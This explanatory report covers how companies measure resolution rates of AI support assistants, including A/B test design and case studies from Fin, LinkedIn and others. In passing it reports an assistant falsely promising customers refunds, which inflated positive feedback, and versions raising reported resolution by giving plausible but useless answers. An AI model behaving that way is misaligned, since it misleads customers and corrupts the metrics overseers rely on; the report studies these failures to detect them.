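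Soft resolutions include conversations with customers who gave up, phoned instead, asked a friend or believed a wrong answer. A customer who believes a wrong answer behaves, at least for a few days, like one who got a right answer. The count can also rise when the service gets worse, for instance when slow replies make more people leave.

If every confirmation is genuine, the counts of hard and soft resolutions set limits on the true resolution rate. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 3,000 hard resolutions and 4,000 soft ones. The assistant then solved between 30% and 70% of the problems, depending on how many of the 4,000 customers who said nothing had theirs solved.

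### How the rate can rise while fewer customers get help

Suppose a company compares that assistant, version A, with a new version B. Each gets 3,000 hard resolutions in 10,000 conversations, but B gets 4,400 soft ones.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard resolutions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Soft resolutions | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| **Reported resolution rate** | **70%** | **74%** |
| Share of soft resolutions that were real | 60% | 50% |
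| Soft resolutions that were real | 2,400 | 2,200 |
| All real resolutions | 5,400 | 5,200 |
| **Real resolution rate** | **54%** | **52%** |

The last figure comes from a simple formula, which again assumes that all the confirmations were genuine:

real resolution rate = (hard resolutions + share real × soft resolutions) / all conversations

This could happen if version B attempted questions that version A had passed to human agents. Some customers would get a plausible but useless answer and leave. The number of conversations counted as resolved even though the customer left with an unsolved problem rises from 1,600 to 2,200. The real loss may be larger than the two-point fall, because human agents would probably have solved many of the problems that version B attempted instead of passing on.

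A dashboard would show the reported resolution rates of 70% and 74%, but the company has to estimate separately how many soft resolutions were real (60% for version A and 50% for version B). Version B would match version A if about 54.5% of its soft resolutions were real, so a drop of about 5.5 points in that share is enough to cancel the four-point gain in the reported rate.

### Escalation as the outcome

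A company can avoid interpreting silence by counting escalations, since it records whether a customer asked for a human. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Peng, Swiatek and colleagues, 2023) describes an early field trial in which Microsoft did this. The chatbot helped Microsoft's own software developers with login and access problems. From May to October 2023, the company randomly assigned each session either to the existing bot, in which users clicked through a flowchart to find documents, or to a GPT-based bot that used the same documents to answer typed questions. Dissatisfied users could escalate to an engineer.

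Developers escalated 66 of 835 sessions with the GPT-based bot (7.9%) and 99 of 578 with the old one (17.1%). These figures cover only sessions in which the user engaged with the bot, fewer than half of the 3,296 total. With the new bot, engagement meant asking a question and getting a response, while with the old one, using any function counted. The engagement rates did not differ significantly, so this probably didn't distort the result much. Microsoft allowed ten minutes of an engineer's time per escalation. At the old bot's rate, the 835 sessions would have produced about 77 more escalations, or roughly 13 hours of work.

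The test assigned sessions rather than people to each bot, so a developer who asked the same question in two sessions could see both bots. Peng and colleagues therefore checked 263 first sessions from the final month. The escalation rate was 6.3% with the GPT-based bot and 20.4% with the old one, so repeat visits don't seem to explain the difference.

The trial didn't measure whether the developers got their access. Some may have asked a colleague or followed a wrong answer. But few could give up, because a developer who is locked out can't do any work. A low escalation rate is weaker evidence that a chatbot helped shoppers, because someone with a question about a delivery fee can buy elsewhere.

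It also matters which event counts as an escalation. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an A/B test of a new support assistant at Airbnb. The share of replies that Airbnb classed as "hard escalation" fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the "soft escalation" share fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the number of customers who reached a human stayed roughly the same. Had Airbnb counted only the assistant's replies, it might have wrongly expected a large saving in staff time. The share of customers who solved the problem themselves rose by 5.1 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to +12, so the test doesn't establish an improvement.

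### Checks that narrow the gap

Repeat contact is usually the easiest check. The company counts the customers who come back through any channel within a set period. Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy*, a guide for buyers, suggests 24 to 48 hours. Some people will return with an unrelated question, but in a randomized test this should happen about equally often in both arms, so a difference in repeat contact is still informative.

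The count should cover everyone assigned to each version, including customers who reached a human. If the company looked only at soft resolutions, a version could improve its figure by handing all difficult cases to staff, who would then deal with the repeat visits.

T-Tech's test shows why this check should be reported alongside the automation rate, which Stoianov and colleagues say does not necessarily measure resolution. The new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, but the rate of repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9%. If both figures refer to the same conversations, at least 9.7% of them ended without a human and were followed by another contact, even if all the customers in the 19.2% that reached a human also came back. Some of these customers must have had new questions, but an automation rate of 80.8% clearly doesn't mean that the agent resolved 80.8% of problems.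 The new agent still did better than the old bot, which had a higher rate of repeat contact.

Repeat contact misses customers who give up for good and those who discover a wrong answer after the repeat-contact window closes. A survey can reach some of them, and it works better a few days after the chat than at the end of it. The question should be whether the problem is solved. Asking about satisfaction is less useful because a customer who has just been falsely promised a refund may be satisfied with the chat.

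Surveys are limited because most people don't answer them. Suppose a company emails 1,000 randomly chosen customers with soft resolutions, 200 reply, and 140 of those (70%) say their problem is solved. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the other 800 had their problem solved, to 94%, if all of them did. Phoning a small random sample of the people who didn't reply would narrow this range more than emailing another 1,000 customers.

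Expert reviewers can read a random sample of soft resolutions whether or not the customers respond. They should see the customer's records as well as the conversation, but not which version gave the answer. They also need a "can't tell" option, because a conversation may contain perfect instructions without showing whether the customer managed to follow them. In the example above, this check would supply the missing 60% and 50%. However, reviewing 400 soft resolutions from each version would leave a margin of error of about three points on the difference in real resolution rates, which is too wide to confirm a two-point fall.

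T-Tech's professional assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the conversations they reviewed with the new agent, compared with 25.9% with the old bot. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, they found critical errors in 0.7%, below the company's 5% limit. These results make it unlikely that the agent raised its automation rate by giving more bad advice. But the assessors were looking for errors, and an answer without errors can still fail to solve the user's problem.

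Language models can do this kind of review at scale. Zendesk uses one to separate verified resolutions from contained ones, and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a model to classify a conversation as resolved before counting it. Like a human reader, a model that reads only the conversation can't see what happened outside it, and the model also makes other mistakes. The company can measure those mistakes by having people label some of the same conversations, as it would for a hallucination judge.

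The company's own records give the firmest evidence when the request leaves a trace. The login system shows whether a customer got in after asking about a password, and the payment system shows whether a requested refund went out. Fin's guide similarly treats an issue as still open if the customer needed an action completed and only got instructions. Records are less useful for questions that may lead to no action, such as whether a warranty covers water damage. They can also mislead when the right answer is "no", because a customer correctly told that an order is too old to refund will have no refund on record. The team therefore has to define the expected result for each type of request.

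Each of these checks covers only some customers, but they fail in different ways. If version B has more soft resolutions but also more repeat contacts and fewer successful logins, the company has good reason to doubt that B resolves more conversations.

### Payment per resolution

Many vendors now charge per resolution, so the definition of a resolved conversation affects the buyer's bill as well as the measured results. Eoghan McCabe, Fin's chief executive, argues for this pricing in *The Customer Service Revolution*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The vendor earns more when its assistant solves more problems, and the buyer saves staff time. Under per-conversation pricing, the vendor earns the same whether or not the assistant improves. McCabe says Fin's customers preferred paying per resolution when the company surveyed them. This pricing also put the early risk on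 the vendor, which launched Fin at $0.99 per resolution while expecting each one to cost $1.21 to deliver.

A buyer may save a lot of money even if the vendor counts resolutions generously. Intercom estimated that its own human agents cost $26 per resolution, including salaries and offices. At $0.99 per reported resolution, version A in the example would cost $6,930, or $1.28 per problem actually solved.

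But version B would cost $7,326, so the vendor would earn $396 more for solving 200 fewer problems. Tabacof acknowledges this danger, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The Fin team also tracks positive feedback and customer satisfaction to guard against this.

Fin's vendor earns $0.99 if the customer leaves after Fin guesses at an answer, but nothing if the customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question. Tabacof says that how often Fin asks questions has a huge effect on some of its metrics. A team that picks versions by resolution rate could therefore unintentionally end up with an assistant that asks too few questions.

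Some older rules were looser. One of Zendesk's earlier web chat tools counted a resolution if a customer clicked on a single suggested article and didn't then seek more help or complain. Zendesk's current policy of billing only verified resolutions is stricter, and it gives up revenue from conversations that other vendors would charge for. TechRadar reports that Zendesk calls the verification independent, but Zendesk owns the model that does it. Info-Tech Research Group, a technology analyst firm, calls the claim "unverifiable" without something like Quality Score, a planned Zendesk feature that will assess every conversation, though that would still be the vendor's own assessment. Buyers can check more independently by having their own staff review a random sample of the billed resolutions.

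Ada lets buyers mark a classification as wrong, but it uses the feedback to improve its model and doesn't change the label. Fin's guide advises buyers to ask whether customers confirm the resolutions and whether the vendor tracks repeat contacts. It says the gap between deflection and true resolution can be 20 to 30 percentage points, though it gives no data. The same guide advertises an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin without saying how much of it customers confirmed. Fin's definition includes assumed resolutions, so buyers have reason to ask Fin the same questions.

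A company can pay by the vendor's definition of a resolved conversation and still judge the assistant by the company's own definition. To do that, it needs to keep records of the underlying events, such as confirmations, the assistant's last message, transfers and later contacts. If a vendor changes its definition, the company can then recalculate old and new results by the same rule. It can also use the records to compare two vendors whose published rates are based on different definitions.

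## Designing and running the live A/B test

Once a company has defined what counts as a resolved conversation, it can run an A/B test to find out whether a new version of its assistant resolves more of them. Most of the important decisions come before the test starts, because a team that chooses its metric or stopping date after seeing results can nearly always find an apparent improvement.

### Writing the plan

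Suppose an assistant handles 1,500 conversations a day and resolves 71% of them. The team has written a new prompt and hopes it will do better. A plan for the test could look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new prompt raises the resolution rate by two percentage points |
| Main metric | Share of conversations that count as resolved after 72 hours |
| Guardrails | Repeat contact within 72 hours, hallucinations flagged by an LLM judge, response time, error rate |
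| Assignment | By user, half to each version |
| Size | 9,500 conversations per version |
| Duration | Two full weeks, plus 72 hours for late replies |
| Start | 5% of users for three days, left out of the final analysis |
| Analysis | Once, at the end, with earlier looks only for safety problems |

The plan has one main metric because each extra metric is another chance for a random difference to look like success. The other metrics help interpret the result. In Intercom's *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (2025), a new model for deciding when to hand customers to a human significantly raised the resolution rate in an A/B test. Confirmed resolutions also rose significantly, so the gain probably didn't come only from customers giving up.

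Each guardrail metric needs a limit on how much it can worsen, since "no significant change" may mean that the test was too small. Suppose 29% of customers normally come back, about the rate in T-Tech's test, and the team will accept a rise of up to two points. With 8,000 customers per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about ±1.4 points. If the measured rise is 0.3 points, the true rise is probably below 1.7, and the new version passes. If the measured rise is 1.0, the true rise could be as high as 2.4, so the new version fails even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

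### Assigning users

The usual way to assign users is to hash each user's ID together with the test's name, which gives a number that looks random. Users with numbers in the lower half of the range get the old version and the rest get the new one. The same user always gets the same version, and a different test name reshuffles everyone, so two tests running at once don't split users the same way.

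Assigning each conversation separately is simpler, but it can credit results to the wrong version when customers return. If a customer gets a wrong answer from the new version on Monday and a right one from the old version on Tuesday, the test credits the old version with the resolution and may not count the repeat contact against the new one. Fin still usually randomizes by conversation, as Tabacof noted in *Slower Feels Smarter?* (2025). That experiment deliberately slowed some replies, so a customer who got a slow reply would probably get a normal one in their next conversation.

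Assigning users by ID doesn't always keep the test groups separate. A visitor who isn't logged in may appear as two users on a phone and a laptop. In business software, colleagues may share answers, so it can be safer to assign whole companies to one version.

### How many conversations the test needs

The required size depends on the difference the team wants to detect and on how often it is willing to be wrong. Significance at the 5% level means that if the versions are equally good, the test will declare a difference 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the difference is as large as the team assumed, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations needed in each arm is approximately:

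*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference is squared, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many conversations.

| Rates to tell apart | Conversations or answers per arm |
|---|---|
| Resolution, 69.6% and 73.1% | 2,600 |
| Resolution, 71.1% and 73.1% | 7,900 |
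| Resolution, 71.1% and 72.1% | 32,000 |
| Hallucination, 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| Hallucination, 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

The last row applies only if the judge labels every answer correctly. With an LLM judge that has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, detecting the same difference would take about 800,000 answers per arm because of its false positives. For rare errors, a live test can therefore detect only very large increases, such as a tenfold one. Detecting smaller changes requires an offline set of hard cases, where hallucinations are common enough to measure.

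The formula also treats every conversation as independent, but one customer's conversations tend to end alike. A customer with an unusual account problem may fail to get help three times in a row, and those three failures give less information than failures by three different people. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of conversations per user, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes for the same user, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The formula is exact only when all users have the same number of conversations, and a few very frequent users can push the design effect higher. With 1.4 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1.2, so the team needs 20% more conversations, or about 9,500 per arm instead of 7,900. At 1,500 conversations a day, the total of 19,000 takes just under 13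 days.

The plan rounds this up to two weeks because people who write on a Sunday may have different problems from those who write on a Monday. Even a company with enough traffic to finish in an afternoon should run the test for at least one full week.

### Intercom's comparison of Fin Apex with other models

A two-point difference is also what Intercom reported when it launched its own answering model. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), a post from 26 March by chief executive Eoghan McCabe, said that Apex 1.0 resolved more issues than any other available model. Intercom gave the percentages to VentureBeat, which published them:

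| Model writing Fin's answers | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Intercom didn't publish the number of conversations behind these rates or their margins of error. The sample was probably large enough. Fin was handling more than two million conversations a week, so a live test could have collected 7,900 per arm in under two hours. In a post the following month, Fin said the results came from production tests over six months.

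It is unclear how Intercom ran the comparison. A fair one would assign conversations at random to all four models over the same period. It would also tune the prompts for each model, since Tabacof told The Experimentation Edge that a newer model seldom matches the old one in every situation if a team simply swaps it in. If the prompts were written for Apex, they could account for part of its lead. VentureBeat reported an average resolution rate of 67% across Fin's customers, lower than all four rates in the comparison, so the comparison probably covered an easier mix of conversations or weighted customers differently.

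Intercom's post also reports that a large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% after the switch to Apex. Ordinary drift can't easily explain a sudden seven-point jump, but a before-and-after comparison at one customer that Intercom chose to mention provides little evidence about the average customer. By September 2026, when Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of Fin, the advertised average had risen from 67% to 76%. That rise doesn't measure Apex's effect either, since Fin's customers and other parts of the product had also changed.

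The same result can also look larger or smaller depending on whether a company reports it as a relative change or in percentage points. On its developer page, Fin advertises a resolution rate "2.8% higher" than the latest frontier models, which is the two-point difference divided by 71.1%. Intercom also reported 65% fewer hallucinations than Sonnet 4.6 without giving either rate. A fall from 2% to 0.7% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.07% are both 65% reductions, but the first would prevent 13 hallucinations in 1,000 answers and the second about one. According to Fin, Apex 2.0, the current version, has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0. That would be a gain of 2.6 points if customers previously confirmed a resolution in 30% of conversations, but less than one point if they did so in 10%.

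### Starting small and checking the split

A new version should pass offline tests before any customer sees it. *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how Intercom first runs each new OpenAI model on transcripts of real support conversations, then compares resolution rates and customer satisfaction in a live test. LinkedIn first tries new ways of running its assistant in new workflows with little traffic, and the system can return to the previous version if a guardrail fails.

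The test starts with a small share of users for a few days to catch serious faults, such as a broken account look-up. Fin watches error rates on a live dashboard and may stop a test within an hour or two. However, these first days can miss rarer problems. In the example plan, 5% of users for three days gives about 225 conversations. Even if reviewers find no serious errors in them, the true rate could be over 1%.

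The team should leave these days out of the final comparison, because mixing periods with different splits can make equally good versions appear to differ. Suppose both versions resolve 60% of conversations in the first week, because of a payment fault, and 70% in the second. The company has 10,000 conversations each week and gives the new version 10% of them in the first week and 50% in the second. Overall, the new version resolves 68.3% and the old one 63.6%, only because a larger share of the old version's conversations came from the first week.

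Keeping the new version's share small throughout the test is safer for customers but requires more traffic. Detecting the two-point difference takes about 43,000 conversations in total with a 10/90 split, compared with 15,800 with an even split. Fin made this trade-off in its test of slower replies, giving the slowest version 1% of conversations and the control 90%.

Once the split is even, the team should check that the arms are about the same size. With random assignment, the difference between the two counts should seldom exceed twice the square root of their total, or 200 for 10,000 users. A much larger gap is called a sample ratio mismatch. It usually means that one arm is missing users, who may differ from the rest. For instance, if the new version crashes on long conversations and the crashed ones never reach the database, the new version will look better than it is. Tabacof lists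 this check among the most important items on Fin's test dashboard.

### Looking at results early

Checking the results every few days and stopping as soon as the difference is significant raises the false positive rate far above 5%. With five evenly spaced checks, two equally good versions will appear to differ about 14% of the time, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy is to analyse the main metric once, at the planned sample size. Tabacof reads automatic reports on Fin's tests almost every morning, but the team typically waits until a test reaches a set time or sample size before deciding whether to release a change.

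A team that wants the option of stopping early can divide the 5% chance of a false positive in advance among its planned looks at the data. It might require a p-value below 0.5% at the halfway point and below 4.5% at the end, which keeps the total chance of a false positive at or below 5%. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions are equally good.) Statisticians call this alpha spending. More elaborate versions account for the overlap in data between looks, which allows less strict thresholds for the same 5% total.

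### LinkedIn's test

Wang and colleagues published one of the most complete accounts of a live A/B test of a support assistant. LinkedIn compared its existing agent, which had a handwritten prompt and a fixed search process, with a new agent that decides when to search and whose prompt is continually rewritten by an automatic process. Half the users were assigned to each agent, and each user kept the same one throughout the test.

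LinkedIn planned a four-week test with interim looks but ended it after two weeks. By then the effects were stable, and they were significant even after an alpha-spending correction for these looks. The team also reports power above 99.9%, but if it calculated this from the observed effects, the figure adds no information beyond the p-values.

| Outcome | Old agent | New agent | Difference (95% interval) | Data |
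|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serve on product and technical questions | 33.7% | 42.7% | +9.0 points (8.4–9.6) | 88,651 conversations |
| Self-serve on cancellations | 61.9% | 66.6% | +4.8 points (3.8–5.7) | 40,924 conversations |
| Routing to the correct human team | 38.2% | 68.8% | +30.6 points (23.6–37.6) | 356 decisions per version |

LinkedIn used the Holm correction because testing three main outcomes instead of one raises the chance of at least one false positive. The correction ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by three, the next with 5% divided by two, and the largest with 5%, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. All three of LinkedIn's p-values were far below 0.01%, so they all passed.

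The intervals in the table treat conversations as independent, but users in the cancellation test averaged about 1.53 conversations each. When LinkedIn reran the analysis with users as the unit, the z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) fell from 10.0 to 8.1. The squared ratio of the two scores gives a design effect of about 1.5, which widens the cancellation interval to about 3.6–5.9 points but doesn't change the conclusion.

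The routing result is the largest of the three but is based on the least data. It also came from a fixed set of labelled cases, so it is closer to an offline test than to a measurement of live customers' outcomes. The improvement is still convincing, since even the lower end of the interval is 23.6 points. If both agents routed the same 356 cases, LinkedIn could have compared them more precisely by counting the cases that only one of them got right.

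LinkedIn also monitored escalations, ratings, response time, satisfaction and moderation incidents, and says that none got worse. It doesn't publish the figures, so readers can't tell how large a decline the test could have ruled out. The test also can't show which part of the new agent helped, because LinkedIn introduced the new prompt, the new search method and the continuing updates together. To separate the effects of two changes, a company can run a factorial test with four arms: the old agent, each change alone, and both changes together. LinkedIn's optimization process typically runs weekly, so the new agent may have changed during the test, and the result may reflect the whole updating process rather than one fixed version.

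### Two checks on the published counts

LinkedIn also published the number of users and conversations in each arm, which allows readers to practise two useful checks. These are the figures for product and technical questions, with the last three rows calculated from the others:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 35,867 | 34,334 |
| Conversations | 42,982 | 45,669 |
| Self-serve rate | 33.7% | 42.7% |
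| Conversations per user | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Conversations not self-served | 28,500 | 26,200 |
| Conversations not self-served, per 100 users | 79 | 76 |

The arms differ by 1,533 users, which is 5.8 times the standard deviation expected for an even random split (265, the square root of the total). A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million such splits. The cancellation arms were well balanced, with 13,442 and 13,308 users, so there is no sign of a general fault in LinkedIn's assignment. It is more likely that the new agent affected who was counted. For example, it may have classified some requests differently, removing a few users from the group with product or technical questions. A team can avoid this by counting everyone who was assigned, or by classifying requests with the same software in both arms before either agent replies.

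A result can still hold despite an imbalance like this. Suppose that 1,533 users are missing from the new agent's arm, that each would have had 1.33 conversations, and that the agent would have resolved none of those conversations. Its self-serve rate would be 40.9%, still 7.2 points above the old agent's.

The unit of measurement also needs checking, because users of the new agent had more conversations each, and a rate per conversation can hide repeat visits. If a customer has three conversations and gets help only in the third, those count as two failures and one success, while a customer who escalates immediately counts as one failure. The first customer has the higher self-serve rate, 33% compared with 0%, despite taking more time.

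LinkedIn's apparent saving in human work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. The share of conversations not self-served fell by 14%, from 66.3% to 57.3%, but the total number of these conversations fell by only 8%, and the number per counted user by 4%. The extra conversations could mean that people liked the new agent and brought it more questions, or that they had to come back with the same problem. The published counts can't distinguish these explanations, but a repeat-contact rate that matched visits by topic could. The simplest safeguard is to report the outcome per assigned user alongside the rate per conversation.

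### Fin's testing programme

LinkedIn's paper describes one large test, while Fin runs one to two dozen at any time. In the interview with The Experimentation Edge, a podcast hosted by a company that sells testing software, Tabacof said that Fin has run thousands of tests and released hundreds of the changes it tested. Fin tests many bug fixes and even prompt edits as small as a comma or a full stop. Anthropic's Claude now does most of the test setup, and staff review its code.

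This is possible because Fin can collect millions of conversations in a few days, while a typical offline evaluation has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The main aim of testing a small edit is to show that it does no harm. With a million conversations per arm and a resolution rate near 71%, the margin of error on the difference between arms is about ±0.13 percentage points, so a difference near zero rules out all but a very small drop in the resolution rate.

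With so much data, however, a statistically significant improvement can be too small to matter. *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin* (Yarullin, 2025) reports that a new model for ordering search results raised the resolution rate in a test with 1.5 million conversations, with a p-value below 1%. Fin withheld the size of the gain. A test that large could reach this p-value with a gain of only 0.2 percentage points. But the new model also cut the cost of this step by 80%, so even a tiny gain would have justified the change.

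Tabacof guessed that 20–30% of tests succeed, but Fin doesn't track the rate and he isn't sure how to define it. For example, if the team restarts a test after a fault in its first hour, that could count as one test or two, and some tests compare systems that nobody intends to release.

Running this many tests produces many false positives. If a company runs 12 tests with 12 metrics each and none of the changes has any effect, about seven of the 144 results will still be significant at the 5% level, and about half of those will look like improvements. Within a single test, the chance of at least one significant result is 46% if the metrics are independent. Metrics such as resolution and escalation move together, so false positives will tend to cluster in a few tests, but the expected total is still about seven.

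Choosing a main metric in advance largely solves the problem of false wins. A change with no effect then has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement, so 100 tests would produce at most two or three false wins on average. If 20 of the 100 tests won, at least 17 of those wins would probably be real. These estimates no longer hold if the team can pick whichever of the 12 metrics went up. Tabacof says Fin has a short list of summary metrics and a far longer list for diagnosis. He also warns against rerunning a favoured idea until one test comes out positive.

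When a result is surprising, Fin sometimes runs a second test or extends the first. A new test is better evidence because extending the first keeps any lucky early results in the data. A change with no effect has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to improve the same metric in two separate tests.

Tests that run together can also interfere with each other. One test might add a prompt instruction to ask for an order number, and another an instruction to keep replies to one sentence. Each might work well alone but badly with the other. Independent assignment makes this problem visible, though it doesn't prevent it, because some users get neither change, some get one and some get both. Fin's dashboard includes this analysis. With 15 tests there are 105 pairs, and about five will appear to interact by chance, so the team should probably act only on large interactions.

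### When a company can't randomize

Some changes, such as edits to the knowledge base, are hard to split between users. In May 2025, Intercom launched a feature that reads unresolved conversations and suggests new or corrected help content for a business to approve. Parfenov (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach to Measuring the Impact of Improved RAG Content*, explains why an A/B test was impractical. Each business would have needed a second copy of its help centre that received urgent corrections but not the suggestions. It would also have had to accept extra work for its support staff while some customers got the old content.

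Parfenov instead compared conversations after the fact:

1. A conversation counted as treated if Fin had answered from at least one piece of content that the feature had added or changed.
2. An embedding model turned the summary of each customer's questions into a vector. The software paired each treated conversation with the untreated one whose vector was most similar, and discarded poor matches.
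3. A statistical model trained on untreated conversations predicted how often each conversation would have been resolved without the new content, given its topic and date. Subtracting the predicted difference within each pair corrected for imperfect matches and for other improvements to Fin during the period.
4. The average remaining difference gave the effect on treated conversations. Multiplying it by the share of conversations that were treated gives the effect on a business's overall resolution rate.

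Across about 1,000 businesses, the estimated gain in the first month averaged 1.23 percentage points, weighted by size. Individual gains ranged up to about 10 points, and only one of the negative results was statistically significant. Parfenov doesn't give an interval for the average.

The estimate is useful, but it depends on the matched conversations being alike in everything else that affects resolution. This is doubtful because conversations counted as untreated when the search failed to find an available new article. Those conversations were probably less likely to be resolved, which would make the new content look more effective. The feature also picked topics with unresolved conversations, and some of them would have recovered from an unusually bad month without any edits. On the other hand, for eight of the ten most active businesses, the published overall gain is about half to two-thirds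 of the figure step 4 would give. Parfenov doesn't explain this gap, but it could mean that 1.23 points understates the gain.

A business could get stronger evidence by randomizing the timing of edits. For example, when staff approve 40 non-urgent suggestions, 20 chosen at random could go live immediately and the other 20 two weeks later. During those two weeks, the business compares conversations on the two sets of topics, classifying each conversation by the customer's question rather than the article Fin used. This needs only one help centre. But 40 topics are a small sample, however many conversations each one has, so the business would need to repeat the test over several batches.

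### When traffic is small

A company with 1,000 conversations a month would need almost 16 months to detect a two-point improvement from 71.1%. In one month, it could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points. Small companies should therefore save live tests for big changes, such as replacing the whole assistant, and test small changes together in one release.

A team can also measure the change only in the conversations it could affect. Suppose a new refund procedure raises resolution from 60% to 70% for the 10% of customers who ask about refunds. Across all conversations, this is a one-point gain, which takes about 32,000 conversations per arm to detect. Among refund requests alone, detecting the gain takes about 350 per arm, or 700 in total, which would come from about 7,000 conversations of all kinds. As in LinkedIn's case, the team has to identify these requests the same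 way in both arms.

For everything else, a small company has to rely mainly on offline tests. These measure only the quality of the answers, but running both versions on the same stored questions removes the variation between customers, so a few hundred cases can reveal a difference that would take thousands of live conversations to detect. The company can then release the new version to everyone in stages, watch the guardrails, and keep the old version ready. It can also ask its vendor for results from tests across many customers, with the number of conversations and the margin of error, and check whether results from its own traffic differ greatly.

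## When live results mislead

A live test can favour the worse assistant even when it is large, properly randomized and analysed only once. Randomization can establish that a new version raised the metric, but the team has to look at what customers saw and how they responded to find out whether it did so by solving more problems.

### Promises that customers liked

Fin once gave the model that writes its answers more of the earlier conversation, expecting it to understand customers' problems better. Tabacof told The Experimentation Edge that positive feedback rose sharply in the live test, but so did hallucinations, which Fin tracks with LLM judges. Fin falsely promised some customers that it would process their refunds. Such promises weren't very common, but there were enough to show up in the hallucination metric.

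The two increases were probably connected. A customer who has just been promised a refund has good reason to answer "yes" to "Did that help?" and won't discover for days that the promise was false. Tabacof thought hallucinations had caused much of the extra positive feedback. Counting only Fin's hard resolutions would not have solved this problem, because a false promise produces the confirmation that a hard resolution requires.

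The team held back the release because the change failed the hallucination guardrail. They looked through offline results for the new kinds of hallucination, added instructions against them to the prompt, and ran a second live test. This time hallucinations didn't rise, and roughly half the gain in positive feedback remained, so Fin released the change. Fin hasn't published the rates. The lost half of the gain may have come from false promises, but the new instructions could also have made some good answers more cautious. Reading a sample of positively rated conversations from each test would help distinguish between these explanations.

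Satisfaction ratings are a weak check on this kind of failure. *GAUGE* (2026) compared ratings of customer-service conversations from an earlier benchmark in the τ series with an automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that a panel of three people rated as satisfactory. That was close to the failure rate across all the conversations, so a good rating barely helped predict whether the agent had succeeded.

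### A slower assistant with better scores

In late 2024, Fin's managers wanted to know how much harm slow replies were doing. The engineers had already used the easy ways to speed Fin up, so they slowed some replies down instead. Tabacof reports that 90% of conversations had no added delay, while 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% had delays of 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds. This distribution roughly matched the delays customers already experienced, because an unusually slow reply might have made people react to the experiment itself.

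| Outcome | What Fin expected from longer delays | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed (soft) resolutions | Rise | Rose |
| Confirmed (hard) resolutions | Fall | Rose by about 0.4 points at the longer delays |
| Negative feedback | Rise | No increase, and possibly a fall |
| Satisfaction score | Fall | No clear change |
| Share of customers answering the satisfaction survey | No prediction | Rose at the longer delays |

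The overall resolution rate rose by up to two percentage points. Most of the increase came from customers who left without replying. If a customer gives up waiting before Fin answers, the conversation can still count as resolved, even though nobody read the answer.

People leaving early can't explain the extra confirmations, though, because they don't confirm anything. Tabacof's manager insisted on checking the data and running more experiments. In one, the team slowed down Fin's predecessor, a much faster bot that didn't use a language model. In the other, a change under test had made Fin two seconds faster, so the team added an arm with that change and a two-second delay. Both gave similar results.

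Tabacof's best guess is that customers take a longer wait as a sign of more effort. Some had complained that Fin answered emails suspiciously quickly. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found a similar effect in a controlled experiment at New York University. They asked 240 people to do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the model's thoughtfulness at 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. They also found the replies more useful at 9 seconds than at 2, but no more useful at 20. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the model was thinking.

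The NYU result supports only part of Fin's. The effects were small. Delay changed only two of the seven quality ratings and didn't affect how often people wrote prompts or copied the output. Most of Fin's gain came from customers leaving, and the NYU study can't show how many real customers would leave because its participants were paid to finish their tasks.

Fast replies may make customers suspicious even when a human sends them. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long field experiment with 138 support agents and more than 250,000 conversations. When a human using AI-suggested replies took over from a failed chatbot and answered very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their mood.

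Whatever the explanation, a change in speed can hide or imitate a change in quality. Two points is also the lead that Intercom reported for Fin Apex over GPT-5.4. To separate speed from quality when a new version is faster, Fin adds a third arm. For example:

| Arm | Version | Speed | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Normal | 70% |
| B | New | Five seconds faster | 70% |
| C | New | Slowed to match A | 71% |

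Comparing C with A shows a one-point gain from the better answers, and comparing B with C shows a one-point loss from the extra speed. With only A and B, the team would have seen no difference and might have dropped a good change. Tabacof thinks Fin made a similar mistake with its largest speed improvement, which took several attempts before it stopped hurting the metrics. Fin's team had blamed the prompt, but some of the harm came from the speed. If a new version is slower, a team can add an arm that delays the old one by the same amount.

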